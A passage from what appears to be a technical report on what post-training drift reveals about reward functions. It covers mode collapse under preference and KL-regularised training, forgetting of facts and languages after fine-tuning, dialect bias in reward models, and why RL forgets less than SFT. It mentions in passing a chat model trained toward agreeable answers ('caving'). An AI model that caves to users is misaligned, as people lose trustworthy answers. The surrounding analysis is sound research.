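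$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. Among equally good answers, the quality term cancels, so the shift depends only on their base probabilities.

Suppose a base model has three equally good coffee jokes, which it tells 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so $\gamma = 3$. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%. The bias behind this shift is small. The first joke scores only $0.2 \times \ln 2.5$, or 0.18 points, higher than the third, so a rater comparing the two would choose the first only about 55% of the time.

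In practice, the reference policy is usually the SFT model rather than the base model. The base model's probabilities then enter only through the bias, raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$, and multiply the SFT model's probabilities.

### Testing raters at equal correctness

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

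Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, raters found it more helpful about 59% of the time (odds of 1.42 or 1.47 to 1, depending on the base model). Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave slightly smaller values of $\alpha$, between 0.46 and 0.49.

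These values need converting before they go into the formula for $\gamma$, because the researchers fitted them to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 20-token answers, a bias of 0.57 per unit of the average is only $0.57/20 \approx 0.03$ per unit of the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, that makes $\gamma$ about 1.3, and the three jokes would end up at 55%, 28% and 17%, so the output would not collapse onto one joke. With $\beta = 0.01$, $\gamma$ would be nearly 4 and the first joke would get 86%. The measured bias can therefore produce severe repetition, but among jokes this close in probability it does so only if the KL penalty is weak.

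It is less clear whether the fitted $\alpha$ is a bias, because two correct answers can differ in quality. One may be clearer, better organised or more to the point, and well-written text is probably also more likely under a base model. Length could also contribute, since the pairs weren't matched for it, raters often like longer answers, and the later tokens of a long answer tend to be easier to predict. A stricter test would match answers on quality and length, or have writers produce a familiar and an unusual version of the same content.

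The researchers also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more likely one in 52% to 62% of pairs. These datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so some of the excess over 50% must come from ordinary differences in quality. In one dataset, UltraFeedback, the judge was GPT-4, and the psychology of human raters can't directly explain GPT-4's preference for likely text.

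Independent evidence suggests that reward models favour common words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and found that the models overvalued more frequent tokens. Raters may not be the only source of this preference, so a developer with unbiased raters could still end up with a reward that favours typical text. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, regardless of their training data.

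### Variety that a different prompt brings back

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after its prompting method, which asks a model for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of a single response. If a collapsed model gives only the most likely response to any prompt, it will answer "tell me a joke" with the same joke every time, but it will answer a request for a distribution with a list that resembles the variety in the pretraining text. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average of ten replies closely matched how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus. When asked directly to name a state, models mostly gave California or Texas.

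The clearest results on lost variety come from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter open model whose developers released the checkpoint from each training stage. Researchers had the models continue poems and scored how much the continuations varied in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%.

| Stage | Asking for one poem at a time | Asking for several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 20.8% | about 30% |
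| After DPO | 10.8% | about 30% |

After DPO, the model retained 66.8% of the base model's variety with the new prompt and 23.8% with the ordinary one. The weights were the same in both measurements, so the model must still have been able to produce the extra variety. By this report's definition, most of the variety lost with the ordinary prompt was suppressed rather than erased.

The same numbers make typicality bias less likely to be the main cause. Under the ordinary prompt, variety fell by 24.6 points during SFT and by another 10 points during DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model was trained on any preference data, though some of the variety lost during SFT was presumably incoherent text.

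Much of the recovery also comes from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. Across several commercial and open models, variety on the joke task was 30.0% with the direct prompt, 58.8% when the prompt asked for five jokes without probabilities, and 62.5% with probabilities. When a model writes five jokes in one reply, the earlier jokes are in its context and it can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate conversations. Variety could therefore improve even if the model hasn't recovered the base model's distribution. The match with the pretraining corpus is better evidence that the distribution was recovered, but it covers a list of 50 names rather than poems.

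Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B. The instruction therefore affected its answer, but it always gave the more probable option. When asked to write out the distribution in a single reply, GPT-4o gave the correct percentages. Over five tasks of this kind, the average total variation distance from the requested distribution was 0.52 for repeated sampling and 0.03 for description.

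The survey experiment is more informative, because describing a distribution already in the prompt takes little more than copying. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys. In the usual method, the model answers as one simulated person after another, each with a stated age, income, party and so on. For 57% of the combinations of person and question they tested, it gave the same answer on all 50 tries. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from those of real respondents, but when the model was asked once for the distribution of opinion, its estimate was only 0.22 away. The model therefore held considerably more information about the range of public opinion than its simulated people expressed.

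Base models also sampled poorly in these tests, but they did better than tuned models. Across three model families, the average distance from the target distribution was about 0.2 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones. In one of these families, Mistral-7B, the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45 even though the developer describes the tuning as SFT without RLHF. For Olmo 2, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Evidently the collapse can start without a preference reward, although DPO made it worse.

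Variety that fine-tuning has only suppressed may be recoverable, but its suppression is weak evidence about the reward. Fine-tuning tends to suppress abilities whatever its objective, and a different prompt should help restore variety whether the cause was biased raters, a weak penalty or imitation of a narrow set of examples.

### Collapse when the reward is correct

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that perfect optimisation of a correct reward usually leads to little variety. Their argument follows from the tilt formula. Comparing two answers to the same prompt makes $Z$ cancel and leaves

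$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, which the researchers call a commonly used value, if two answers start out equally likely, a 0.1-point advantage in reward makes one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A reward model almost never gives two jokes the same score, so even tiny score differences that reflect real differences in quality would leave the model with only one joke.

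Answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, whatever the value of $\beta$. Correct answers in RLVR usually get equal rewards, so training does not make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one.

The researchers present both cases as causes of collapse, but only unequal rewards explain a *loss* of variety among good answers. With equal rewards, the ideal policy keeps all the reference policy's variety among correct answers, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$ in the typicality account. The three jokes show the difference, again with $\beta = 0.1$. In the last column, their true quality scores are 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

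| Joke | Before | Equal quality, typicality bias | Equal quality, no bias | Unequal quality, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 78% | 50% | 9% |
| Second | 30% | 17% | 30% | 15% |
| Third | 20% | 5% | 20% | 75% |

Typicality bias and unequal quality both concentrate about three quarters of the probability on one joke. They pick opposite ones.

When the better answer is less probable under the base model, $\beta$ determines which answer training favours. In one of the researchers' simulations, a common answer earned a reward of 0.75 and an answer about seven times rarer earned 1. The formula makes them equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.13$. As predicted, training favoured the common answer with $\beta = 0.15$ and the better one with $\beta = 0.10$.

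Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that the standard penalty tends to settle on the first good solution, and proposes approximating the forward KL instead. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this tendency mainly affects models too simple to represent several peaks at once, and show that either direction can produce a varied or a collapsed policy, depending on $\beta$ and the rewards. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the ideal policy never gives zero probability to an answer the reference policy could produce. The probability is indeed never zero, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will almost certainly never be sampled in practice.

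The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is to change the reward. Their method first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers, it finds the one that the reference policy considers most likely, called the anchor $z$, and gives every good answer $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The rarer a good answer was, the larger its bonus. Under the tilt formula, the bonus cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all good answers become equally likely. In the joke example, the second joke would get 0.05 extra points and the third 0.09, and each joke would have a probability of one third.

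This is the typicality formula with the sign reversed. Setting $\alpha = -\beta$ gives $\gamma = 0$, which makes all the good answers equally likely. The remedy also removes any other differences in reward above the threshold, so it should help whether the collapse came from biased raters or from over-magnified differences in quality, and we can't tell from its success which was the cause.

The remedy partly succeeded on a creative-writing test with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ordinary GRPO training slightly lowered the number of clearly distinct answers, from 4.01 to 3.96, while the remedy's two versions raised it to 4.14 and 4.62. But variety of meaning, measured with vectors, fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under GRPO and was no higher with the remedy (0.186 and 0.193).

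### Common answers grow faster

GX-Chen and colleagues ran another experiment whose result their formula doesn't fully explain. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce 1 or 2 at random, with one point for either number and nothing for any other output. The ideal policy would keep the model's original odds between 1 and 2. Instead, across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With the modified rewards, many runs produced a nearly even mix.

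Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that concerns the path of training rather than its end point. Expected return is the average reward, and an ordinary gradient step on it hardly moves rare answers, as an earlier section noted. For a simple model with one adjustable logit per answer, Sinha and colleagues show that gradient ascent changes the odds between answers $i$ and $j$ at the rate

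$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

where $p$ is an answer's current probability and $A$ is its advantage. If two answers have the same reward, they have the same advantage, and the rate becomes $A(p_i - p_j)$. As long as worse answers keep the average down, $A$ is positive and the more common answer pulls ahead.

Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 30% and 10%, and a wrong answer 60%. In a numerical solution of the equation, the correct answers reach about 90% and 7% by the time the wrong one has fallen below 4%. The odds between the two correct answers rise from 3:1 to about 13:1, even though the reward treats them identically. The tilt formula would have kept the odds at 3:1.

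The paper calls collapse inevitable, but that needs some qualification. As the wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches the maximum, the advantage shrinks and the drift becomes very slow. If every answer earned the same reward from the start, nothing would change. The equation also assumes separate logits, but a language model's answers share weights. It assumes no KL penalty either, and although the paper says it holds with one, a penalty adds a pull towards the reference policy that the equation leaves out.

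The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by how often that answer appeared in the current batch. In a simulated grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness, while the scaled version found all four. The method requires counting identical outcomes, which is easy for grid positions or final answers in mathematics but much harder for poems.

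### Telling the explanations apart

The answers that survive fine-tuning can help explain why variety was lost. Typicality bias and the faster growth of common answers both preserve the answers the base model gave most often. If training magnifies differences in quality, the surviving answers are those the reward scored highest, which the base model may rarely have written. Typicality bias is therefore a poor explanation if a chat model keeps telling a joke that was only the third most common from the base model. Imitation of the post-training data can also make a less common answer dominate. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one recurring story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of an open model.

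Varying $\beta$ is a poor way to tell whether typicality bias or differences in quality reduced variety. Typicality bias raises probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$, and differences in quality count in proportion to $1/\beta$, so a stronger penalty should restore variety in either case. But when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty on their summarisation model, the quality of the summaries and their variety for a given post both fell. Neither theory of the ideal policy predicts this, and a strong enough penalty must eventually leave the SFT model unchanged, so the cause probably lies in how training proceeded.

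Rewards with no typicality term give firmer evidence. Neither the checker in the "1 or 2" task nor the reward on the grid favored familiar answers, yet both models collapsed, so typicality bias isn't necessary for collapse. Such rewards don't always cause collapse, though. Karouzos and colleagues report that the Olmo 3 models trained from the base model with RLVR alone kept 93% of the base model's variety of meaning.

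True quality may itself depend on base probability, which is a harder problem. A calibrated model's likelier answers are more often right, so even a perfectly accurate checker rewards them more on average, as in the previous section's sharpening example. More generally, if true quality contains a term $c \ln \pi_{\text{base}}$, training raises the base probabilities to the power $1 + c/\beta$, exactly as a bias of the same size would. We therefore can't tell from the models before and after training whether the reward was misspecified or accurately measured quality.

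Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in preference data and the collapse in finished models, but didn't train a model with the bias removed. A direct test would estimate $\alpha$, subtract the typicality term from the reward, and train two copies of the same SFT model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. If typicality bias matters much, the copy trained on the corrected reward should produce a clearly wider variety of good answers. Raters who judge only quality would also need to compare the two copies' answers. If they found the corrected copy's answers worse, the subtracted term included at least some quality.

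## What lost knowledge says about the reward

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts, even ones the reward never acted on. A lost fact may therefore not be a trace of the reward, although it is easier to assess than a lost joke because nobody has to judge how good the answer was.

### Counting lost answers one at a time

Gains and losses cancel in an average score, which is why Harmon and colleagues count individual questions instead. If $a_i$ is 1 when the answer to question $i$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, raw forgetting is the share of the $N$ questions that went from right to wrong:

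$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}} = 1 \text{ and } a_i^{\text{post}} = 0\}$$

To estimate how many of these changes are only luck, the researchers assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the $k$ options. There are then $k-1$ wrong guesses for every lucky one, so with accuracy $\bar a$, lucky guesses make up $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of all questions. Multiplying the lucky guesses before training by the error rate after it gives the forgetting expected from chance, which they subtract:

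$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

Suppose a model's accuracy on a four-option exam falls from 80% to 70%. The model got 20% of the questions wrong before training, so about 6.7% were lucky guesses. With an error rate of 30% afterwards, chance accounts for $0.067 \times 0.30$, or 2% of all questions. If raw forgetting is 10%, corrected forgetting is therefore 8%. (The paper's text puts it at about 6%, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

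The correction is probably too small because it treats the questions the model guessed before training as no harder than the rest after training. If the model still had to guess on all of them, it would get three quarters wrong, and chance would account for 5% rather than 2%.

### Where the losses fall

Harmon and colleagues applied this count to almost 30 combinations of model and training method, using 12 public benchmarks covering nearly 100 subject areas. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and highest in the groups they call culture and knowledge. Gains were often large in mathematics and logic. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, which compare Meta's base model with its chat model, follow the typical pattern, though the losses in culture and knowledge are among the larger ones. All figures are percentages of the questions in a group, corrected for guessing.

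| Group | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 79.1 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 60.8 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Liberal arts | 64.6 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Logic | 42.5 | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Mathematics | 30.5 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| All groups | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

The model lost about a fifth of what it knew, but the average over all groups doesn't reveal this loss. The share of questions the model knew went from 54.5% to 55.1%.

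The groups cover less than their names suggest. The culture group has only two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films. The knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, along with general trivia. History, geography and law are in the liberal arts group, which has no peak. So the study doesn't show that fine-tuning especially damages cultural knowledge in general.

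Some of the lost answers came from changes in how the models responded rather than from lost knowledge. When the researchers read individual answers, they found that some models trained on code put the answer inside a Python program, and others didn't reply with a letter when the options were numbers. Showing a code-trained model a few worked examples removed much of its apparent forgetting.

The study's biggest limitation for inferring a reward is that it doesn't separate SFT from the stages that use a reward. The comparison of base and chat models covers both, and for reasoning models the researchers pooled the two because the patterns looked similar. One model, INTELLECT-2, was made by applying reinforcement learning to an existing reasoning model. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, but it also hardly improved at the mathematics it was training on, so this result is weak evidence of what a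 stronger reward would do.

Olmo 3's public checkpoints make it possible to compare training stages. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) counted the evidence-supported claims in long answers. The 7-billion-parameter model made more supported claims after DPO than after SFT, though it also refused more often, and a larger share of its claims were supported after RLVR. These are aggregate results, so the model may have lost some facts without it showing, but they give no sign that Olmo's rewards reduced factual accuracy overall.

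### Three readings of a lost fact

The reward may have given lower scores to answers containing the fact. As with the hedges in the earlier example, a developer can test this by deleting the fact from correct answers and scoring them again. But a fact can become rarer in answers even if the reward doesn't penalise it directly, so the developer should also sample ordinary answers to the same prompts and compare the average scores of those with and without the fact.

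The reward may instead never have covered the subject. If no training prompt called for Bengali, or for the sizes of lakes, no answer lost points for getting them wrong, and nothing protected the knowledge while training changed the weights. Searching the training prompts for the subject, the language and the type of question can test this. If they are absent, the reward is less likely to have acted on the fact directly, but their absence wouldn't show what caused the forgetting. SFT can cause forgetting on its own, for instance by teaching the model new facts, as *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes.

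The fact may also be suppressed rather than erased, which is compatible with either of the other readings. Researchers can test for this by asking in other formats or languages and drawing many samples. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed an influential explanation of why a new format might work. In Harmon and colleagues' summary, they found that fine-tuning skews how a model implicitly identifies its task, rather than erasing what it can do. A model fine-tuned on thousands of chat requests may treat an unfinished sentence as another chat request. A prompt unlike the fine-tuning data should then work better, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites the same work as finding that a different prompt can restore lost abilities.

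Access to the weights allows further tests. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) divides performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a given task, and attributes much apparent forgetting to a loss of task alignment. Brief training on a few old examples can restore it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found that fine-tuning on new facts had moved the network's internal representations of all the old facts in one common direction. Removing a single direction from each weight update brought old facts back in a pretrained language model.

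### Harder to reach, or gone

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, tried changing the prompt format and sampling repeatedly. They asked for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes, and accepted any answer within 5% of the true figure. The base models continued an unfinished sentence ("The area of X is"). The tuned models got the question as a chat message and then as the same unfinished sentence. The researchers sampled 8 to 12 answers for each wording, took the most common one, and also recorded whether any of the answers was right.

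| Model | Base | Tuned, chat | Tuned, unfinished sentence | Right answer appeared, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% → 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% → 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% → 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% → 87% |

The old format brought almost nothing back. In Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo, the right answers mostly still appeared among the samples but won less often. In the Gemma 3 models, many stopped appearing. The cost therefore depends on the particular tuning run and isn't a fixed price of making a chat model, although the comparison can't say whether SFT or a reward made the difference. (The percentages are all slightly high, because the researchers reported each model's best wording on the same 100 places they used to choose it.)

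Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 forgot facts it had learned. A dozen samples per wording are too few to show that, judging by *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), in which Yang, Zang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to further train three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reward was one point for a correct short answer to a factual question, with no reasoning allowed. They removed every test question about a fact covered in the training questions, so the models couldn't simply learn the answers.

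On Natural Questions, a standard set of trivia-like queries, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1, from 23% to 37% for Olmo 2 and from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5. Of the questions with no right answer in 128 samples before training, the trained models got 6% to 13% right on the first try. A few of those may be good guesses, but the untrained models came close to the trained ones when they had 256 tries at each question. Training improved accuracy mostly by making answers that were already possible more likely, so an answer missing from 12 samples, or even from 128, may still be in the model.

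Rewarding the recall of some facts improved the recall of others that never came up in training. To check whether a reward covered a fact, a developer should therefore search the training prompts for questions of the same type as well as for the fact itself.

The same experiments show how a poorly designed reward can make a model seem to lack knowledge. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer, Llama's accuracy rose to just 32%, compared with 46% when a language model judged whether the meaning was right. The exact-match reward gave no credit for correct answers that were worded differently. Someone who saw only the resulting model might conclude that it didn't know the facts, or that nobody had rewarded factual accuracy.

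### When the right answer is on the losing side

The clearest case of preference training that penalized correct answers comes from Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*. To teach a model facts that change over time, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on text about 8,819 such facts, each with an old answer, a new answer and the period in which each was true. They then built preference pairs with the reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, assuming this would discourage the model's mistakes.

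But the model had already learned most of the facts. In 85.2% of the pairs, the rejected answer was also correct and differed from the chosen one only in style, such as length or wording. The reward was meant to favor accuracy but mostly favored the style of the reference answers. DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, including any correct fact in it. Average accuracy on questions about old and new facts fell from 88.5% to 73.8%, and accuracy on new facts alone fell from 89.2% to 62.0%.

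To fix this, the researchers had a language model judge which pairs really differed in fact. They kept the labels on those pairs and swapped them on the rest, so that the model's own correct answer counted as chosen. If a share $p$ of the pairs differ in fact and the swapped pairs get a weight $w$, the two pushes on style cancel when

$$p = (1-p)\,w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.148$, each swapped pair gets a weight of about 0.17. This version started from the same model and answers and reached 98.2%.

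Like the test with Olmo's swapped labels, this comparison is good evidence that the labels caused the loss. It is imperfect because the new method also penalises any fall in the probability of a correct rejected answer. The results also come from a single run per model, and the same language model sorted the pairs and marked the final answers. But the same ordering appeared with two other base models.

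Removing the style-only pairs doesn't seem to be enough. On a second benchmark, which tests memory of long stories, accuracy was 56.2% before preference training. Standard DPO without the style-only pairs reached 56.5% at its best, and the full method reached 59.2%. The remaining pairs still differ in style as well as fact, so training on them requires something to counteract the effect of style.

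An investigator who checked the data for the lost facts would find that correct answers had been rejected. The chosen answers contained those facts too, so this doesn't show that the reward penalized them. A test that deletes a detail from an answer should therefore be paired with one that keeps the detail and rewrites the answer in another style. Here, the change in style should move the score far more than the deletion would suggest.

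Forgetting may depend on how far DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, as well as on which answers are rejected. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, argue that DPO makes models forget knowledge because it lowers that probability too far. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's story-memory experiments, accuracy also dropped late in training for every preference method they tried at a high learning rate, including their own.

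### Whose language and knowledge suffers

If rewards and training data reflect some people more than others, the losses should be uneven across groups. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) followed nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families through the stages of training and found quite different patterns for dialects, languages and opinions.

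The dialect test used transcripts of a guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English, and asked the models to name the secret word. The base models' accuracy was low and similar for all three groups, at about 5% for Llama and 8% for Mistral. SFT raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Preference training changed accuracy much less. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17, though no group's accuracy fell. Most of the gap appeared before any preference reward was used.

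Across languages, the models in many cases became more accurate at finding answers in a passage, even though the developers had aimed for English assistants. Bengali was an exception, with losses of 0.8% to 12.7% in all four finished chat models. Ryan and colleagues found that one SFT dataset was 13% non-English but had only 71 Bengali examples among more than a million, and that another had none. The losses fit a lack of coverage, though in the SFT data rather than the reward. No model got significantly worse at multiple-choice reading comprehension in any of the nine languages, including Bengali, so at least part of the ability to read Bengali must have survived.

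The results on countries show that a reward model can be biased without visibly passing that bias on to the language model trained with it. The researchers gave the open Starling reward model 554 opinion questions, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score each of 181 countries as the answer. On average it ranked the United States above 99.4% of the others. Its ranking correlated at 0.93 with American adults' views of the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the preferences of the language model trained on this reward stayed close to its base model's and had little in common with the reward model's.

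Ryan and colleagues explain the lack of drift by coverage, meaning that the reward has nothing to act on if questions like these don't come up in preference training. That is plausible, and it means that a lack of drift doesn't show that a reward is unbiased. Their more general claim, that reward models don't shape preferences outside the training situations, is too strong, because Olmo's caving is a counterexample. The difference may be that the preference for agreeable text appeared in many of Olmo's preference pairs, while a preference between countries matters only in answers that name countries.

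Newer work has directly studied how reward models treat dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models predicted preferences less accurately when the text was in African American Language, which is scarce in preference datasets. Their raw scores were less consistent, with two models clearly preferring mainstream English in one set of texts and slightly preferring African American Language in another. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found that preferences changed with context. Reward models scored isolated words used only in African American English above words used only in standard English, but they sometimes penalised the dialect in full reasoning problems, depending on the task and the model.

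A model that does worse in a dialect wasn't necessarily trained with a reward that penalizes that dialect. Yang found signs of this weakness in base models too. Training steps on the same problem written in standard English and in African American English changed the weights in less similar directions than training steps on two unrelated standard English texts did.

### The case of rare facts

In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of knowledge that seldom appears in training text, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) claim that RLHF suppresses rare details. They say reward models learn from small datasets dominated by common subjects, so the language model either avoids obscure questions, to escape the penalty for a wrong answer, or adopts a generic style that leaves out unusual specifics. They base this on earlier work and don't test it, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

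A reward model might give a lower score to a true statement because few people know it. Two findings support this possibility, though neither shows that it happens. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that they tended to pick a famous wrong answer over an obscure right one. Asked about a French queen, one model chose Marguerite of Valois instead of the less famous Marie de' Medici. Reward models usually start out as language models, so they could inherit this tendency. Christian and colleagues also found that reward models overvalue common words.

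A direct test would give a reward model pairs of short answers with the same phrasing, one true but obscure and the other false but famous. In a second set, the famous answer would be true and the obscure one false. If the reward model makes more mistakes on the first set, it favours famous answers over true ones. Another test would check whether it penalises rare details as such, by adding a correct but obscure detail to one copy of an answer and an equally long familiar detail to another, then comparing the effects on the reward.

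The accuracy gap between famous and obscure facts can also grow when a model is rewarded for accuracy. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) trained six models with a reward based on checking claims against a large body of text. Accuracy rose by 12.3 points on questions about the most popular quarter of subjects and by 7.0 points on the least popular quarter. It rose in every quarter, so these results don't suggest that the reward penalized rare facts overall. However, the reward depends on which names occur together in text, and the researchers suspect that it scores claims about some subjects more accurately than others.

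Yang and colleagues' reward had no such dependence, since any correct answer earned the same point. Training with it still barely changed scores on SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions. Llama went from 5.4% to 4.7%, Olmo 2 from 3.6% to 4.3% and Qwen2.5 from 4.2% to 3.9%. The models hardly ever answered these questions correctly, so the reward had few correct answers to strengthen. Obscure facts can therefore fall behind common ones even when the reward is the same for both.

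## Causes of drift other than the reward

A model can lose abilities during a reward stage for reasons that have little to do with what the reward favoured. Training may have moved the model far from its starting point, used text it would never have written, or strengthened habits it already had. Anyone inferring a reward from drift has to separate the effects of these causes from those of the reward, and researchers have found useful controls for most of them.

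### Distance from the starting model

Suppose two rewards have the same preferences, but one gives twice as many points for everything. In the tilt formula, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the larger reward moves the model further. When the change is small, the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the reference policy is about

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta^2}$$

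where the variance is among answers to the same prompt. Doubling the reward therefore quadruples the divergence. If the model trained on the larger reward also forgets more, the extra forgetting comes from the distance it moved, because the two rewards favour exactly the same things.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether distance predicts forgetting whatever the training method. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of copies with different settings, some by SFT and others by reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with a reward of one point for success and no KL penalty. They then tested each copy on unrelated skills. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the old scores almost unchanged. SFT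 reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, most of all in maths.

To find out why, the team built a problem small enough to train to completion. They trained a three-layer network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, and likewise for odd digits. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

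This rule allows many perfect solutions, and some are much closer to the original network than others. Suppose the network is given a 4 and answers 4 with 70% probability, 8 with 20% and 9 with 10%. Dropping the 9 and rescaling the rest makes it always correct, with a KL divergence from the original of $\ln(1/0.9) = 0.11$. Always answering 8 is also correct, but the divergence is $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.61$. Reinforcement learning tends towards the nearby solution because it reweights answers the network already gives, while SFT moves the network towards the labels, however far they are from its original answers.

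A curve based only on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. This divergence, measured on the new task, averages over the original model's answers, whereas the usual training penalty averages over the trained model's. In the small network, the size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and shifts in internal activity explained 52% to 55%.

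In the best control, the team calculated labels that would lead SFT to the closest perfect solution, and SFT on those labels forgot less than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. So the training method affected forgetting only by changing which answers the network learned to give.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training on a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct policy closest to the starting model. Real training may move the model further than that. In Sinha and colleagues' equation, ordinary gradient steps increase the odds of the more common of two equally good answers over the other, while the closest policy would leave those odds unchanged.

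### Training on the model's own answers

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The team trained each model on one task and measured its average loss on the other tasks, along with a maths test and two safety tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, where a negative loss is a slight improvement.

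| Training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
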